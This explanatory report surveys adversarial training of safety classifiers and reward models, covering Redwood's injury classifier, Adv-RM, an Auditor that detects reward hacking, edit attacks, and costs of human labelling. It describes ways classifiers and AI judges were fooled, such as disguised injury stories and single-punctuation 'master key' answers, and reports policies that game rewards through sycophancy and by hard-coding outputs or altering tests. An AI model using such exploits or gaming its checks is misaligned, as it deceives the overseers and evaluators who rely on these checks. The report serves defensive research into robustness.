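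Paraphrasing had the lowest hit rate, but it probably took the least human time per failure. On the AI alignment podcast AXRP, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler explained that people can check a story for injuries much faster than they can write one. At a hit rate of 21%, labellers check about five paraphrases for each failure they confirm. Contractors with the tool took 13 minutes per failure at best, so paraphrasing saves time if each check takes less than about two and a half minutes, which is probable because the texts are only four sentences long. But each paraphrase repeats the idea of a failure that somebody has already found.

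People labelled about 390,000 snippets, of which about 24,000 were adversarial. This total includes the snippets set aside to test resistance to attack. The first classifier learned from 166,210 ordinary snippets, which the researchers had selected to contain more injuries than usual. They used another 102,297 for tuning and 100,033 for the final test. More than 100 people took part, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels.

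### How the time per failure grew

To measure the effect of the training, the researchers had contractors attack the original classifier and the three produced by successive rounds. The researchers kept the number of training snippets the same for all four by removing an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added. Over 14 days, each contractor switched classifiers from day to day without knowing which one they were attacking. The classifiers now rejected anything with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%, a stricter limit than the 5% used in training. Contractors clocked in and out, and the researchers divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successful attacks.

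Attackers using the tool took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. In a smaller experiment without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. The 44-minute figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes. The time rose with every round, even before the classifier had trained on any tool-assisted rewrites, so some of the protection carried over from one type of attack to another.

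The tool cut the time an attacker needed by 35 to 40%. Even so, contractors with the tool took longer to beat the final classifier than contractors without it had taken to beat the original. Finding 1,000 failures with the tool would take about 220 hours against the original classifier and 430 against the final one.

Most of the human work in this kind of attack is searching. In the final test, labellers confirmed 84% of the tool-assisted rewrites, so 1,000 confirmed failures would require about 1,200 candidates. Labelling each candidate twice, and a third time where the first two labels disagreed, would take roughly 2,500 labels. Even at a minute per label, review would take about 40 hours, compared with 430 hours of searching. A low hit rate therefore matters much less when people search than when a machine produces candidates with almost no effort.

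As adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool, attackers take longer to find each failure, so the rising time shows that the training is working but also means that it takes more labour. A developer needs to know how many failures it takes to double that time. In Redwood's case, the time doubled to 26 minutes after about 6,400 confirmed failures. Suppose that each further doubling took the same number, that people found all of them with the tool, and that the time grew exponentially. As the time rose from 26 to 52 minutes, it would average 26/ln 2, or about 38 minutes, so this doubling would take about 4,000 hours of attack. The next two would take about 8,000 and 16,000 hours, after which an attacker would still need only about three and a half hours to find a failure. Redwood's data cover only the first doubling, so the assumption of equal numbers is a guess. But unless later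 failures improve the classifier more than earlier ones did, the last doubling needed to reach any target time will take the most hours.

### What the training did to failure rates

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the test set. The researchers estimated that, with the classifier filtering the story generator, an injury would get through 3.0 times in 100,000 for the original classifier and 2.2 times in 100,000 for the final one, with confidence intervals that overlapped almost completely. With so few misses, the test could not have detected a modest improvement.

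Deliberate attack is also attractive because failures were originally so rare. Someone reading random filtered outputs would find one in about 33,000, whereas a contractor with the tool could produce one in 13 minutes. The two kinds of failure differ, however, because contractors could write any opening and continuation, including sentences the story generator would almost never produce. The Redwood researchers had considered accepting only text the generator was likely to write, but this would have given contractors another rule to satisfy, and Ziegler told AXRP that looser rules would also yield more data.

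The final classifier did better on adversarial stories, catching many of the rewrites that earlier versions had missed. Earlier versions had also missed most of the rewrites that it still missed, so retraining had created few new weaknesses.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten rewrites against each classifier, without knowing which classifier was which, and found those against the later classifiers less blatant. In the worst rewrite against the original classifier, a character lost a hand, while the worst against the final one only implied that a character's father had died. But a researcher who spent about an hour with the tool got an unmistakable death past the classifier. It began "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with an irrelevant list about camouflaged ships and disguised pilots. The 26 minutes is therefore the time needed to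 find a failure that is often borderline. A blatant one may take longer, though one example isn't enough to estimate how much longer.

Borderline failures are also harder to confirm. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of adversarial snippets, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. Because of a misunderstanding with the vendor, they had no "unsure" option when labelling the test data, so they labelled many doubtful cases "yes". The 84% hit rate is therefore probably too high.

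In the interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for several more nines of reliability, as in 99.99%, but adversarial training added none on ordinary text. It made the classifier more resistant to attacks like those in the training data, but he thought other attacks would probably still work. He partly blamed the broad definition of injury, which meant the classifier had to handle many ambiguous cases. He would now define the target failure more narrowly and train the classifier to reject a wider range of outputs, which would leave a safety margin.

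### Repeated rounds in other language tasks

Redwood could not say whether its contractors' time would have been better spent on ordinary data. Dinan and colleagues had tested a similar question in 2019. They collected 3,000 offensive messages from people trying to fool a classifier, in three rounds of 1,000, and another 3,000 from people who simply wrote something offensive. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are offensive. The classifier trained on adversarial data scored 67.6 on adversarial messages, compared with 41.8 for the one trained on ordinary data. It did worse on ordinary messages, scoring 83.7 to the other's 88.0.

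The advantage of adversarial data grew over the rounds. On messages from the first round of attacks, a classifier trained on 2,000 ordinary examples scored 69.3, close to the 71.8 scored by one trained on 1,000 adversarial examples. On the third round's messages, a classifier trained on 3,000 ordinary examples scored only 13.7, compared with 59.9 for one trained on the same number of adversarial examples. Paying attackers to find easy failures may therefore not be worthwhile, because more ordinary data also corrects them. But Dinan and colleagues compared equal numbers of examples rather than equal hours of work. Attackers earned fewer points with each round, so adversarial examples presumably took more and more effort to produce.

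Nie and colleagues collected far more data, with over 160,000 training examples in three rounds, and recorded the effort.

| Round | Statements that fooled the model | Fooled it and passed checking | Share of apparent successes confirmed | Average tries | Average seconds per confirmed example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% | 6.4 | 355 |
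| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 47% | 7.4 | 337 |

Between the first and second rounds, the time per confirmed example rose by nearly 80%, and the share of apparent successes confirmed by checking fell from 62% to 49%. As real errors became rarer, writers' mistakes and doubtful cases made up more of the apparent successes. The added difficulty can't all be attributed to adversarial data, because the researchers also made other changes for the second round. They switched to a stronger type of model, gave it more ordinary data, and had writers face a model drawn at random from a group so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model.

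The second and third rounds are easier to compare, at least for the Wikipedia passages, because the type of model and the source of the text stayed the same. After the model was trained on another 45,000 examples, writers needed one more try on average to fool it. But the mean time fell slightly and the median stayed at about 189 seconds, perhaps because the writers had become quicker. The rise in human time is much less clear than at Redwood, where the same people attacked old and new classifiers in the same two weeks.

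Training on the failures from one round also left the failures found in the next round largely uncorrected. Nie and colleagues trained the older type of model, which the later attackers had not targeted, on data from the first two rounds. It answered 33.4% of the third round's test questions correctly, no better than guessing among three answers. Adding training data from the third round raised its accuracy to 46.1%. Part of the difference comes from new kinds of text in that round, such as news and fiction.

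Three rounds are too few to tell whether attackers eventually run out of new kinds of failure. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a 20-round experiment on the same inference task. Some crowd workers faced a model that changed between rounds, others a fixed model, and others no model at all. This design separates the value of an improving model from the value of having any model to attack. Because years of full-scale collection would have cost too much, the researchers kept each round small and tested on the same passages they had used for training. Even complete success would therefore show only that people can cover the difficulties of a few passages. A developer would have to extend the work to many more passages to make a model robust in general.

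Models can also become harder to attack without adversarial training. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the AI company Anthropic released 38,961 attacks on language models, about six times the number of snippets that Redwood's contractors wrote or rewrote for training. Among models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, those trained by RLHF were harder to attack the larger they were, while the other kinds, including a plain language model, showed no trend with size. The attackers targeted models that generate text, so the result may not apply to reward models.

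### Weighing the method

The best argument for human attackers is that they can find kinds of failure that nobody has specified. The messages that fooled Dinan and colleagues' classifier in the first round used figurative language more often than ordinary offensive messages did (19% against 11%) and more often required world knowledge (14% against 8%). According to Surge AI, euphemisms and double negatives failed to fool Redwood's classifier, but contractors succeeded by stating what had to happen to prevent an injury and then reporting that it hadn't happened. A program that swaps words for synonyms would be unlikely to find this method.

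Human attackers also judge whether each example they find is a real failure. Redwood tried several automated attacks, including a language model trained to write adversarial examples, but a program that alters a story until the classifier accepts it cannot tell whether the story still describes an injury. Human judgements are often not confirmed, however. Labellers confirmed only 46% of Redwood's handwritten examples, and Nie and colleagues' checkers confirmed about half of the apparent successes. An attacker's judgement is useful as a first label, but it still needs review.

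The strongest objection to using human attackers is their narrow coverage, which is a more serious problem than the price per failure. Ziegler said that the contractors relied on a handful of similar strategies and probably left large parts of the space unexplored. The incentives encouraged this, since reusing a trick that had worked was the quickest way to succeed again. Frequent retraining should force attackers to find new strategies, and Surge AI expected its old ones to fail against each updated model. But Redwood updated the classifier only once while it was collecting rewrites with the tool. Some of the doubling in attack time may therefore be due to the classifier having learned to recognise a few tricks, in which case different attackers would have found it easier to beat.

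Coverage matters even more for a reward model, because a policy will eventually be optimised against it. Human attackers start from text that makes sense and disguise its faults, and few would think to repeat one meaningless string after every passage, as one policy did to get a high score. Attacks also cost more when the text is longer. Redwood's attackers had to alter four sentences about a single property, while someone attacking a chatbot's reward model may have to write a full answer whose faults are real but hard for the model to detect.

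Redwood's contractors wrote fewer than 1,500 training examples from scratch, and paraphrasing turned them into more than 12,000 candidates that people only had to check. This suggests that when attackers' time is scarce, it is best used to find new kinds of failure, while machines produce the variations.

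## Finding failures by automated search

Redwood's paraphrasing model only varied failures that contractors had already found. An automated attacker can also look for new ones, but if it only searches for high scores, it will mostly find good responses, because the reward model is usually right. Every automated method therefore needs a substitute for human judgement to identify poor responses, and its reliability is limited by that substitute.

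### Attacking with a second reward model

Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, uses a second reward model for this purpose. It trains an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores very low. Write r1 for the target's score and r2 for the second model's score, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For response y to prompt x, the attacking policy earns

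r1(x, y) − λ r2(x, y), if r1(x, y) > T(x)

r1(x, y) − C, otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. C is a constant chosen so that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

The large λ discourages responses that both models rate highly. Bukharin and colleagues first considered rewarding any disagreement between the two models, but a policy could then succeed with a response that one model rates as good and the other as superb. With λ at 10, a response that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 3 from both gets −27. Once a response is over the threshold, the policy gains most by making the second model's score as low as possible.

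The attacking policy starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model with 8 billion parameters, and is trained by reinforcement learning. The responses it writes during training are the candidates. A filter keeps those that pass the threshold and have an r1 − λr2 value more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If these values followed a normal distribution, about 1 ordinary response in 40 would exceed that 1.96 cutoff.

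The researchers pair each attack with an ordinary response that the target scores above average, so that the preferred response is not poor. The target still scores the attack higher, so it gets all of these pairs wrong.

Skipping human review works only if a very low score from the second model indicates poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model. Among ordinary responses, the gap between the two models' scores was almost uncorrelated with the gold score (−0.05). Among the attacking policy's responses, where the gap was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement between reward models can thus replace a human label when it is extreme, but is almost useless for judging quality when it is mild.

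Each part of the design contributes to the success rate. The researchers counted a response as a success only if the target scored it above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 93% of 128 prompts. The rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two models, and zero without the threshold.

### What Adv-RM found and what it cost

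Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public test of how often reward models prefer the better of two responses. Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced each response, judged about 50 pairs per method for each model. They confirmed 100% of the attacks on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% of those on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% of those on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. With so few pairs, the last figure could be off by about 11 percentage points either way, but all three rates are far above the 21% that Redwood's labellers found for paraphrases.

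Two simpler attacks did much worse. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded 13% to 20% of the time, and training an ordinary policy for three times the optimal time succeeded 18% to 24% of the time. In the gold-model experiments, the over-trained policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Relying on ordinary policy training to find the reward model's errors would therefore leave annotators with many doubtful cases.

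The failures differed from model to model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model did so for long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model did so for responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, and none transferred between the two Nemotron models. A developer therefore can't collect these failures once and reuse them for every later reward model.

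The retraining experiments used reward models with 8 billion parameters. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs per round made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too similar, so adding more causes overfitting. After two rounds, policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as before. Their best quality, measured with a gold reward model, rose only slightly. The reward model's RewardBench score also barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

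Ordinary RLHF took 224 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors (GPUs), 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total to 672. Each round adds 192 hours to train an attacking policy and 32 to retrain the reward model, which is as much computing as ordinary RLHF. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the additional 448 hours would cost about $900. Even at their fastest, Redwood's contractors would have needed about 430 hours to find 2,000 failures. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and a larger reward model would need more computing. Adv-RM's cost also depends on the number of rounds rather than, as with human attackers, the number of failures found. Further examples from the same round are almost free, but they soon stop being useful.

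Using fewer human labels means that some of the retraining pairs may be wrong. The annotators judged attacks on the three leading models, but not the pairs used to retrain the smaller ones. If 79% of those pairs were real failures, about 210 in every 1,000 would train the reward model to lower its score for a response that was no worse than its partner. The share of wrong pairs may also grow in the second round, when the reward model is more robust and the attacking policy finds fewer real errors. The improvement in policy training suggests that the retrained models tolerated any wrong pairs, but it doesn't show how many they could tolerate.

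### Errors that both reward models make

Adv-RM will miss responses that both the target and the second model overrate. Its objective steers the search away from them, as the example with a score of 3 from both models shows. In the gold-model experiments, the two reward models were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the order of that data. Any mistake the annotators made consistently, or any superficial feature that usually accompanied good responses in the data, would have affected both. Bukharin and colleagues list this as a limitation. A second model trained on different data should share fewer errors with the target, but unless such a model already exists, training one requires more human comparisons.

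*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second reward model with a detector. It trains an attacking policy, the Hacker, to score highly on a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by a small neural network, the Auditor. The Auditor takes as input the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the model's last layer computes the score, and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is r + 0.5 log A, where r is the reward model's score, with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. The two are trained in turns, so the Hacker has to find new exploits as the Auditor learns to recognise the old ones.

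To train the Auditor, Beigi and colleagues needed examples of both kinds. The good ones were responses that annotators had already preferred, checked against a measure of success for each task. The bad ones came from the Hacker, and the researchers chose them by calculation. Suppose that annotators preferred response w to response l, and the Hacker has written h for the same prompt. The calculation uses two quantities:

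G = max(0, (r(h) − r(w)) / |r(w) − r(l)|)

C is the cosine of the angle between the step from l to w and the step from l to h in activation space.

G is large if the Hacker's response scores far above the preferred one. C is close to 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the preferred one does. The product (1 − C)G is therefore large for responses that score very high but differ from the rejected response in a different way than the preferred one does. For example, if w scores 1, l scores 0 and h scores 3, then G is 2, and the product is 0.2 when C is 0.9 but 1.8 when C is 0.1.

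The Auditor trained on the calculated labels detected exploits about as well as one trained on exploits verified directly with task measures. Beigi and colleagues scored detectors by how often they rated a random genuine response above a random exploit, so guessing would score 0.50. The Auditor trained on calculated labels scored 0.82, and the one trained on verified exploits scored 0.80. The reported yield of verified exploits was 0.71, which appears to mean a hit rate of 71%.

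During policy training, the reward r is multiplied by A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3, while the reward model stays unchanged. The Auditor gave genuine responses an average A of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21, so with γ at 2 a typical genuine response keeps about 79% of its reward and a typical exploit about 4%. The researchers also retrained a reward model on the Hacker's responses, which lets their results separate the benefit of better attacks from the benefit of the Auditor. The table gives the figures for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by hard-coding the outputs or altering the tests.

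| Training of the policy | Sycophancy | Code gaming | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% | 142 |
| RLHF with an ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 341 |
| RLHF after Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 198 |
| RLHF after retraining on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% | 184 |
| RLHF with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 157 |

Adv-RM reversed about 60% of the rise in sycophancy that RLHF had caused and about 39% of the rise in code gaming. Retraining on the Hacker's responses raised these shares to 73% and 46%, and the Auditor raised them to 93% and 73%. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share. This is consistent with how the method works, but they did not isolate it as the cause. The Auditor, which produced the larger gain, evaluates every response during training, whereas a policy may eventually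 find a way around a reward model corrected only once.

The Auditor does not learn during policy training either, so a longer run might expose its weaknesses too. It also did not generalise far. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length detected the other with a score of 0.75 to 0.77, but the score was only 0.55 to 0.62 between code gaming and either of those two. Somebody may therefore have to notice each new kind of failure and then run a separate search for it. Training took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs (576 GPU-hours), which are less powerful than the GPUs Bukharin and colleagues used. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, and its designers say that it may not catch failures caused by defects in the human comparisons.

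### Editing responses that people have already judged

Another kind of search edits a response from an existing comparison in a way that can't make it better. If the response's score rises, the reward model has made an error, and no new human label is needed because the original judgement still applies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* applies this method to reward models with 3 billion parameters. Three of its attacks edit a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one. One makes random changes to characters and words, another uses the reward model's gradient to choose token swaps, and the third replaces words with others that a language model rates as likely in context. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and succeeds if the score rises.

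The search for edits is extensive. At every step it tests 256 edited versions and carries the best 16 forward, for up to 512 steps, which amounts to about 131,000 versions of a single response. For training, the researchers made only one edit to each response and added a penalty of

max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²

to the loss, multiplied by a weight. The penalty is zero unless the edit raises the score. They also tried small shifts to the numerical representation of each token, and a separate penalty on any difference in score between a response and its paraphrase. The table shows how often each attack then succeeded on 100 prompts that every model had originally answered correctly.

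| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Everything except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

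Training against one attack often did little against another. Training on gradient-guided swaps, the researchers' version of a standard defence for language models, hardly changed how often inserted sentences succeeded. The combined training gave the best overall protection and raised the average number of character and word edits needed from 98 to 276, but plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time.

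These results show why a failed attack, such as Adv-RM's after its second round, is weak evidence that a reward model has no failures left. A different attack may still work, and so may the same attack with a larger budget. The researchers showed the effect of a larger budget using a model that scores search results. When they tested 64 versions at each of up to 128 steps, adversarial training seemed to cut the attack's success rate sharply. With the full search, which examines 16 times as many versions, the improvement looked much smaller. A developer who stops when one attack fails has tested the model only against that attack at that budget, and needs new attacks to learn more.

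Collecting a very large number of ordinary comparisons had not solved the problem either. The researchers attacked three public reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 26 million comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, but inserted sentences succeeded more often on larger models.

The combined method took little compute, about 36 H100 GPU-hours for a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and needed no new labels. It improved policy training modestly. An AI judge compared responses from two 8-billion-parameter policies, one trained with the robust reward model and one with an ordinary reward model. It preferred the first policy's responses 46.3% of the time and the second's 42.6% under the weaker of two KL penalties, and 46.1% and 39.9% under the stronger one, with ties in the rest. The robust reward model also kept the policy closer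 to its starting point.

Labels made this way are correct only when the rule behind them holds. Scrambling the characters of a bad response will almost never improve it, but a plausible word swap might, and the researchers acknowledge that many such swaps may be legitimate in context. In one of their examples, a guide to building a generator of racial slurs outscored a refusal after 195 swaps. By then, its last steps had partly become warnings about the dangers of sharing such material. The earlier steps were still harmful, so the reward model was probably wrong, but someone would have to read the response to check. Some of the 97% may therefore be changes in quality rather than failures of the reward model.

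### Rewording, mismatched answers and empty answers

Reward models also fail on fixed edits, chosen without a search for the worst one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, such as adding quotation marks, introducing typing errors or renaming the variables in a program. Each transformation changed the prompt or both responses in a pair, and should not have affected which response was better. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct solution always had its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%, because the reward models had learned the format along with the mathematics.

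Wu and colleagues then had a language model paraphrase each training response and penalised the reward model for scoring the two versions differently. After this training, transforming the test lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points instead of 16.6 on difficult conversations, and by 15.8 instead of 20.7 on reasoning. The training also helped against transformations quite unlike paraphrasing. On the untransformed test, however, accuracy dropped by 1.7 to 5.7 points, depending on the category. Some of that lost accuracy may have come from the reward model's use of shortcuts such as the answer format, but on safety questions accuracy fell on the transformed test as well.

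Paraphrasing did much better here than in the table above, where it gave almost no protection, most likely because the tests differ. reWordBench applies the same transformations to every reward model, while the attacks in the table try thousands of edits and keep whichever the reward model scores highest. A policy in training also searches for high scores, so robustness to fixed changes probably overstates robustness during RLHF. Paraphrases are also an imperfect source of labels. Wu and colleagues checked a small number by hand and found them reasonable, but could not guarantee that every paraphrase kept the meaning.

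Responses to other prompts can also provide labels without human annotation. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses them to stop reward models from rewarding features unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. It adds responses from elsewhere in the dataset and labels pairs by two rules: a response written for the prompt is better than one written for another prompt, and two responses both written for other prompts tie. A long, neatly formatted answer to the wrong question then counts as a bad answer, so the reward model can no longer rely on length and formatting.

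The rules yield 14 new pairs for every human comparison, and most are too easy for the reward model to learn anything from. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an existing reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept only those on which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This is a simple form of adversarial search in which the rules have already supplied every label. The search expanded 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million, which implies that about 35% of the tested pairs met the condition.

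Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult conversations, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The effect on policies was larger. In best-of-64 sampling, the share of responses that beat GPT-4's, corrected for length, rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average response shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models this way and found the method a strong competitor to Adv-RM, although policy training was more stable with Adv-RM. They noted that developers could use both.

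The first rule assumes that even the rejected response to a prompt is acceptable, and so better than an irrelevant one. That seems doubtful for harmful requests, where the rejected response may contain dangerous advice and an irrelevant answer would be safer. The dataset included such comparisons, yet accuracy on safety questions still rose from 78.5% to 83.9%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) extends the approach with generated responses designed to separate the features that determine quality from those that merely accompany it.

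Some responses can be labeled wrong without comparison or human review because they obviously don't solve the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave ten nearly empty responses, which it calls "master keys", to models that decide whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of answers that consisted only of a punctuation mark, such as a colon. The paper's own reward models, built to resist these inputs, accepted almost none of them. But ten hand-picked inputs are a narrow test. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes an automated search that finds short sequences that fool other judges far more often than the original ten do.

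### Which failures still need a person

Developers can label a failure without new human feedback when a simple rule connects it to something people have already judged. Scrambling a sentence in a response doesn't make it better, a paraphrase is about as good as the original, and an answer to another question is usually worse than an answer to the one asked. Some failures far from ordinary text are just as easy to label, since a developer can be confident that almost any ordinary story continuation is better than gibberish. Leike and colleagues' worry about the volume of labels largely no longer applies to such cases, because the extra data takes computing time rather than human work.

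The hard cases lie between these extremes. A fluent, relevant answer may contain a false claim, flawed reasoning or flattery in place of a correction, and no general rule ranks it above or below an ordinary response. Programs can settle some of these cases, for example by running hidden tests on code or comparing a result with a known solution. For open-ended questions, a person or a comparably trusted AI judge has to decide. Hard cases may become a larger share of the total as developers remove the cruder errors, and a KL penalty that keeps policies close to normal text also pushes their exploits toward these subtler failures.

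Even when a rule supplies the labels, someone has to decide whether the rule is sound and check it on a sample. Collecting three labels on each of 200 randomly chosen pairs is enough to estimate a hit rate of around 80% to within about 6 percentage points, if the labels are accurate. That takes 600 labels, while full review at the same hit rate takes 3,750 to obtain 1,000 confirmed failures. The sample shows roughly how many of the pairs are wrong but not which ones, so if too many are wrong, annotators have to review the rest.

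## Labelling the failures

When no rule can label a candidate, a reviewer reads the prompt, the high-scoring response and usually an ordinary response to the same prompt, then decides whether the high-scoring response is worse. Bukharin and colleagues let their annotators answer that one response was better or that the two were of similar quality. Only a judgment that the high-scoring response is worse confirms a failure. A tie costs just as much to review but gives the developer no error to correct.

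Reviewers only have to judge which of two responses is better, which makes labelling easier. Lambert points out that the preferred response can itself be wrong, as long as it is better than the alternative. A reviewer can therefore reject a response full of gibberish without knowing the correct answer.

In other ways the task is harder than an ordinary comparison, since a response that fools the reward model may fool people too. Lambert lists several biases that annotators can pass on to models, including a preference for long or heavily formatted responses, flattery and good openings. A search for high-scoring responses tends to find ones with these features.

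Annotators also can't see some flaws without expertise or outside checks. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 26 million comparisons from public data, using both people and language models to check the labels. Their annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. To measure how much these checks helped, the researchers gave the same annotators three similar batches of comparisons, each with a different level of help, then trained a reward model on each batch. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points, from 71.0. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had notes on the type of task and what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 with the full set of tools. The batches already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the unaided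 labels may have added nothing.

Some pairs have no right verdict. Liu and colleagues found many in which the user's request was vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. They discarded any pair that an annotator could not decide on. The same rule makes sense for adversarial candidates, although the developer still has to pay the annotator for reading them.

### How voting multiplies the labels

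The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several and take the majority. Suppose that each annotator is right 75% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority of three annotators is right if all three are right (0.75³, or 42.2%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also 42.2%), for a total of 84.4%. Five annotators reach 89.6%, and nine reach 95.1%.

Developers can save some labels by stopping once a majority agrees. Asking two annotators, and a third only if they disagree, always gives the same verdict as asking all three, and takes 2.4 labels on average. A panel of five that stops as soon as three agree takes 3.8 on average.

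The assumed accuracy of 75% is not too pessimistic. Two annotators with that accuracy would agree 62.5% of the time. The simulated annotator in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), built from real human comparisons, gave the same label twice about 62% of the time. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 84%. But these conversions assume that every comparison has a right answer, and some disagreement comes from differences in taste.

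Labelling errors do more damage when real failures are rare, because annotators then have more harmless candidates to mislabel as failures. The table shows what share of the failures identified by majority vote are real, for annotators who are right 75% of the time.

| Labels per candidate | Accuracy of the majority | If 80% of candidates are real failures | If 20% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
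| 1 | 75.0% | 92% | 43% | 3% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 96% | 57% | 5% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 97% | 68% | 8% |
| 9 | 95.1% | 99% | 83% | 16% |

With a good automated attacker, a single label per candidate may be enough. But in the earlier example of 100,000 candidates at a hit rate of 1%, three labels per candidate would identify about 840 real failures, and annotators would also wrongly mark about 15,500 good responses as failures. Training on that mixture would mostly teach the reward model to lower the scores of good responses. The 300,000 labels are therefore too few unless the annotators are much more accurate. A developer could send only the apparent failures back for further votes.

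### When everyone makes the same mistake

Voting removes errors only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the candidates but only 15% of the time on the rest, which are fluent answers with a well-hidden false claim. Their average accuracy is 75%. A majority vote of five raises it only to about 80%, and adding more votes does not help, because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong about the deceptive answers.

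Agreement between annotators is a poor guide to label quality when their errors are correlated. Two of these annotators would agree about 80% of the time, compared with 62.5% if their errors were independent. A developer who monitored agreement would conclude that the labels had improved, although voting now corrects far fewer errors.

Annotators with different backgrounds are less likely to share a blind spot. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a public dataset, MultiPref, of 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The official label is a majority vote, which gives the experts no extra weight. If both experts object to a response that both crowdworkers like, the vote is a tie, even though one would expect this split when a flaw is visible only to experts. For adversarial candidates, it would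 make more sense to treat such a split as a warning and pay for another expert. MultiPref also includes how long each annotator took and whether the preference was clear or slight, which could help identify labels that need a second look.

### What a label costs

Little information about prices is public, and Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. His chapter, which describes practice as of 2026, puts the total price of a fairly small contract, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, at about $500,000. The price per comparison depends on how many usable comparisons the buyer ends up with. If the contract supplied 50,000, each would cost $10, and discarding a fifth of them would raise the price of each remaining one to $12.50. Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches, while annotators and developers are still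 working out what they want.

The cost of expert review depends as much on how long it takes as on the hourly rate. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, a reviewer who needs two minutes to spot gibberish costs $2 per label, and one who needs 20 minutes to check a proof costs $20. Three such proof checks would cost $60 per candidate. Liu and colleagues chose not to pay for expert annotation and used language models with tools for pairs their annotators could not judge.

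The market also suits large orders better than the small, irregular ones that adversarial training produces. According to Lambert, vendors favour customers with big budgets, and buyers have to book work on mathematics and coding weeks in advance. A developer who suddenly needs 2,000 expert labels to check one round of attacks may have to wait or pay more.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

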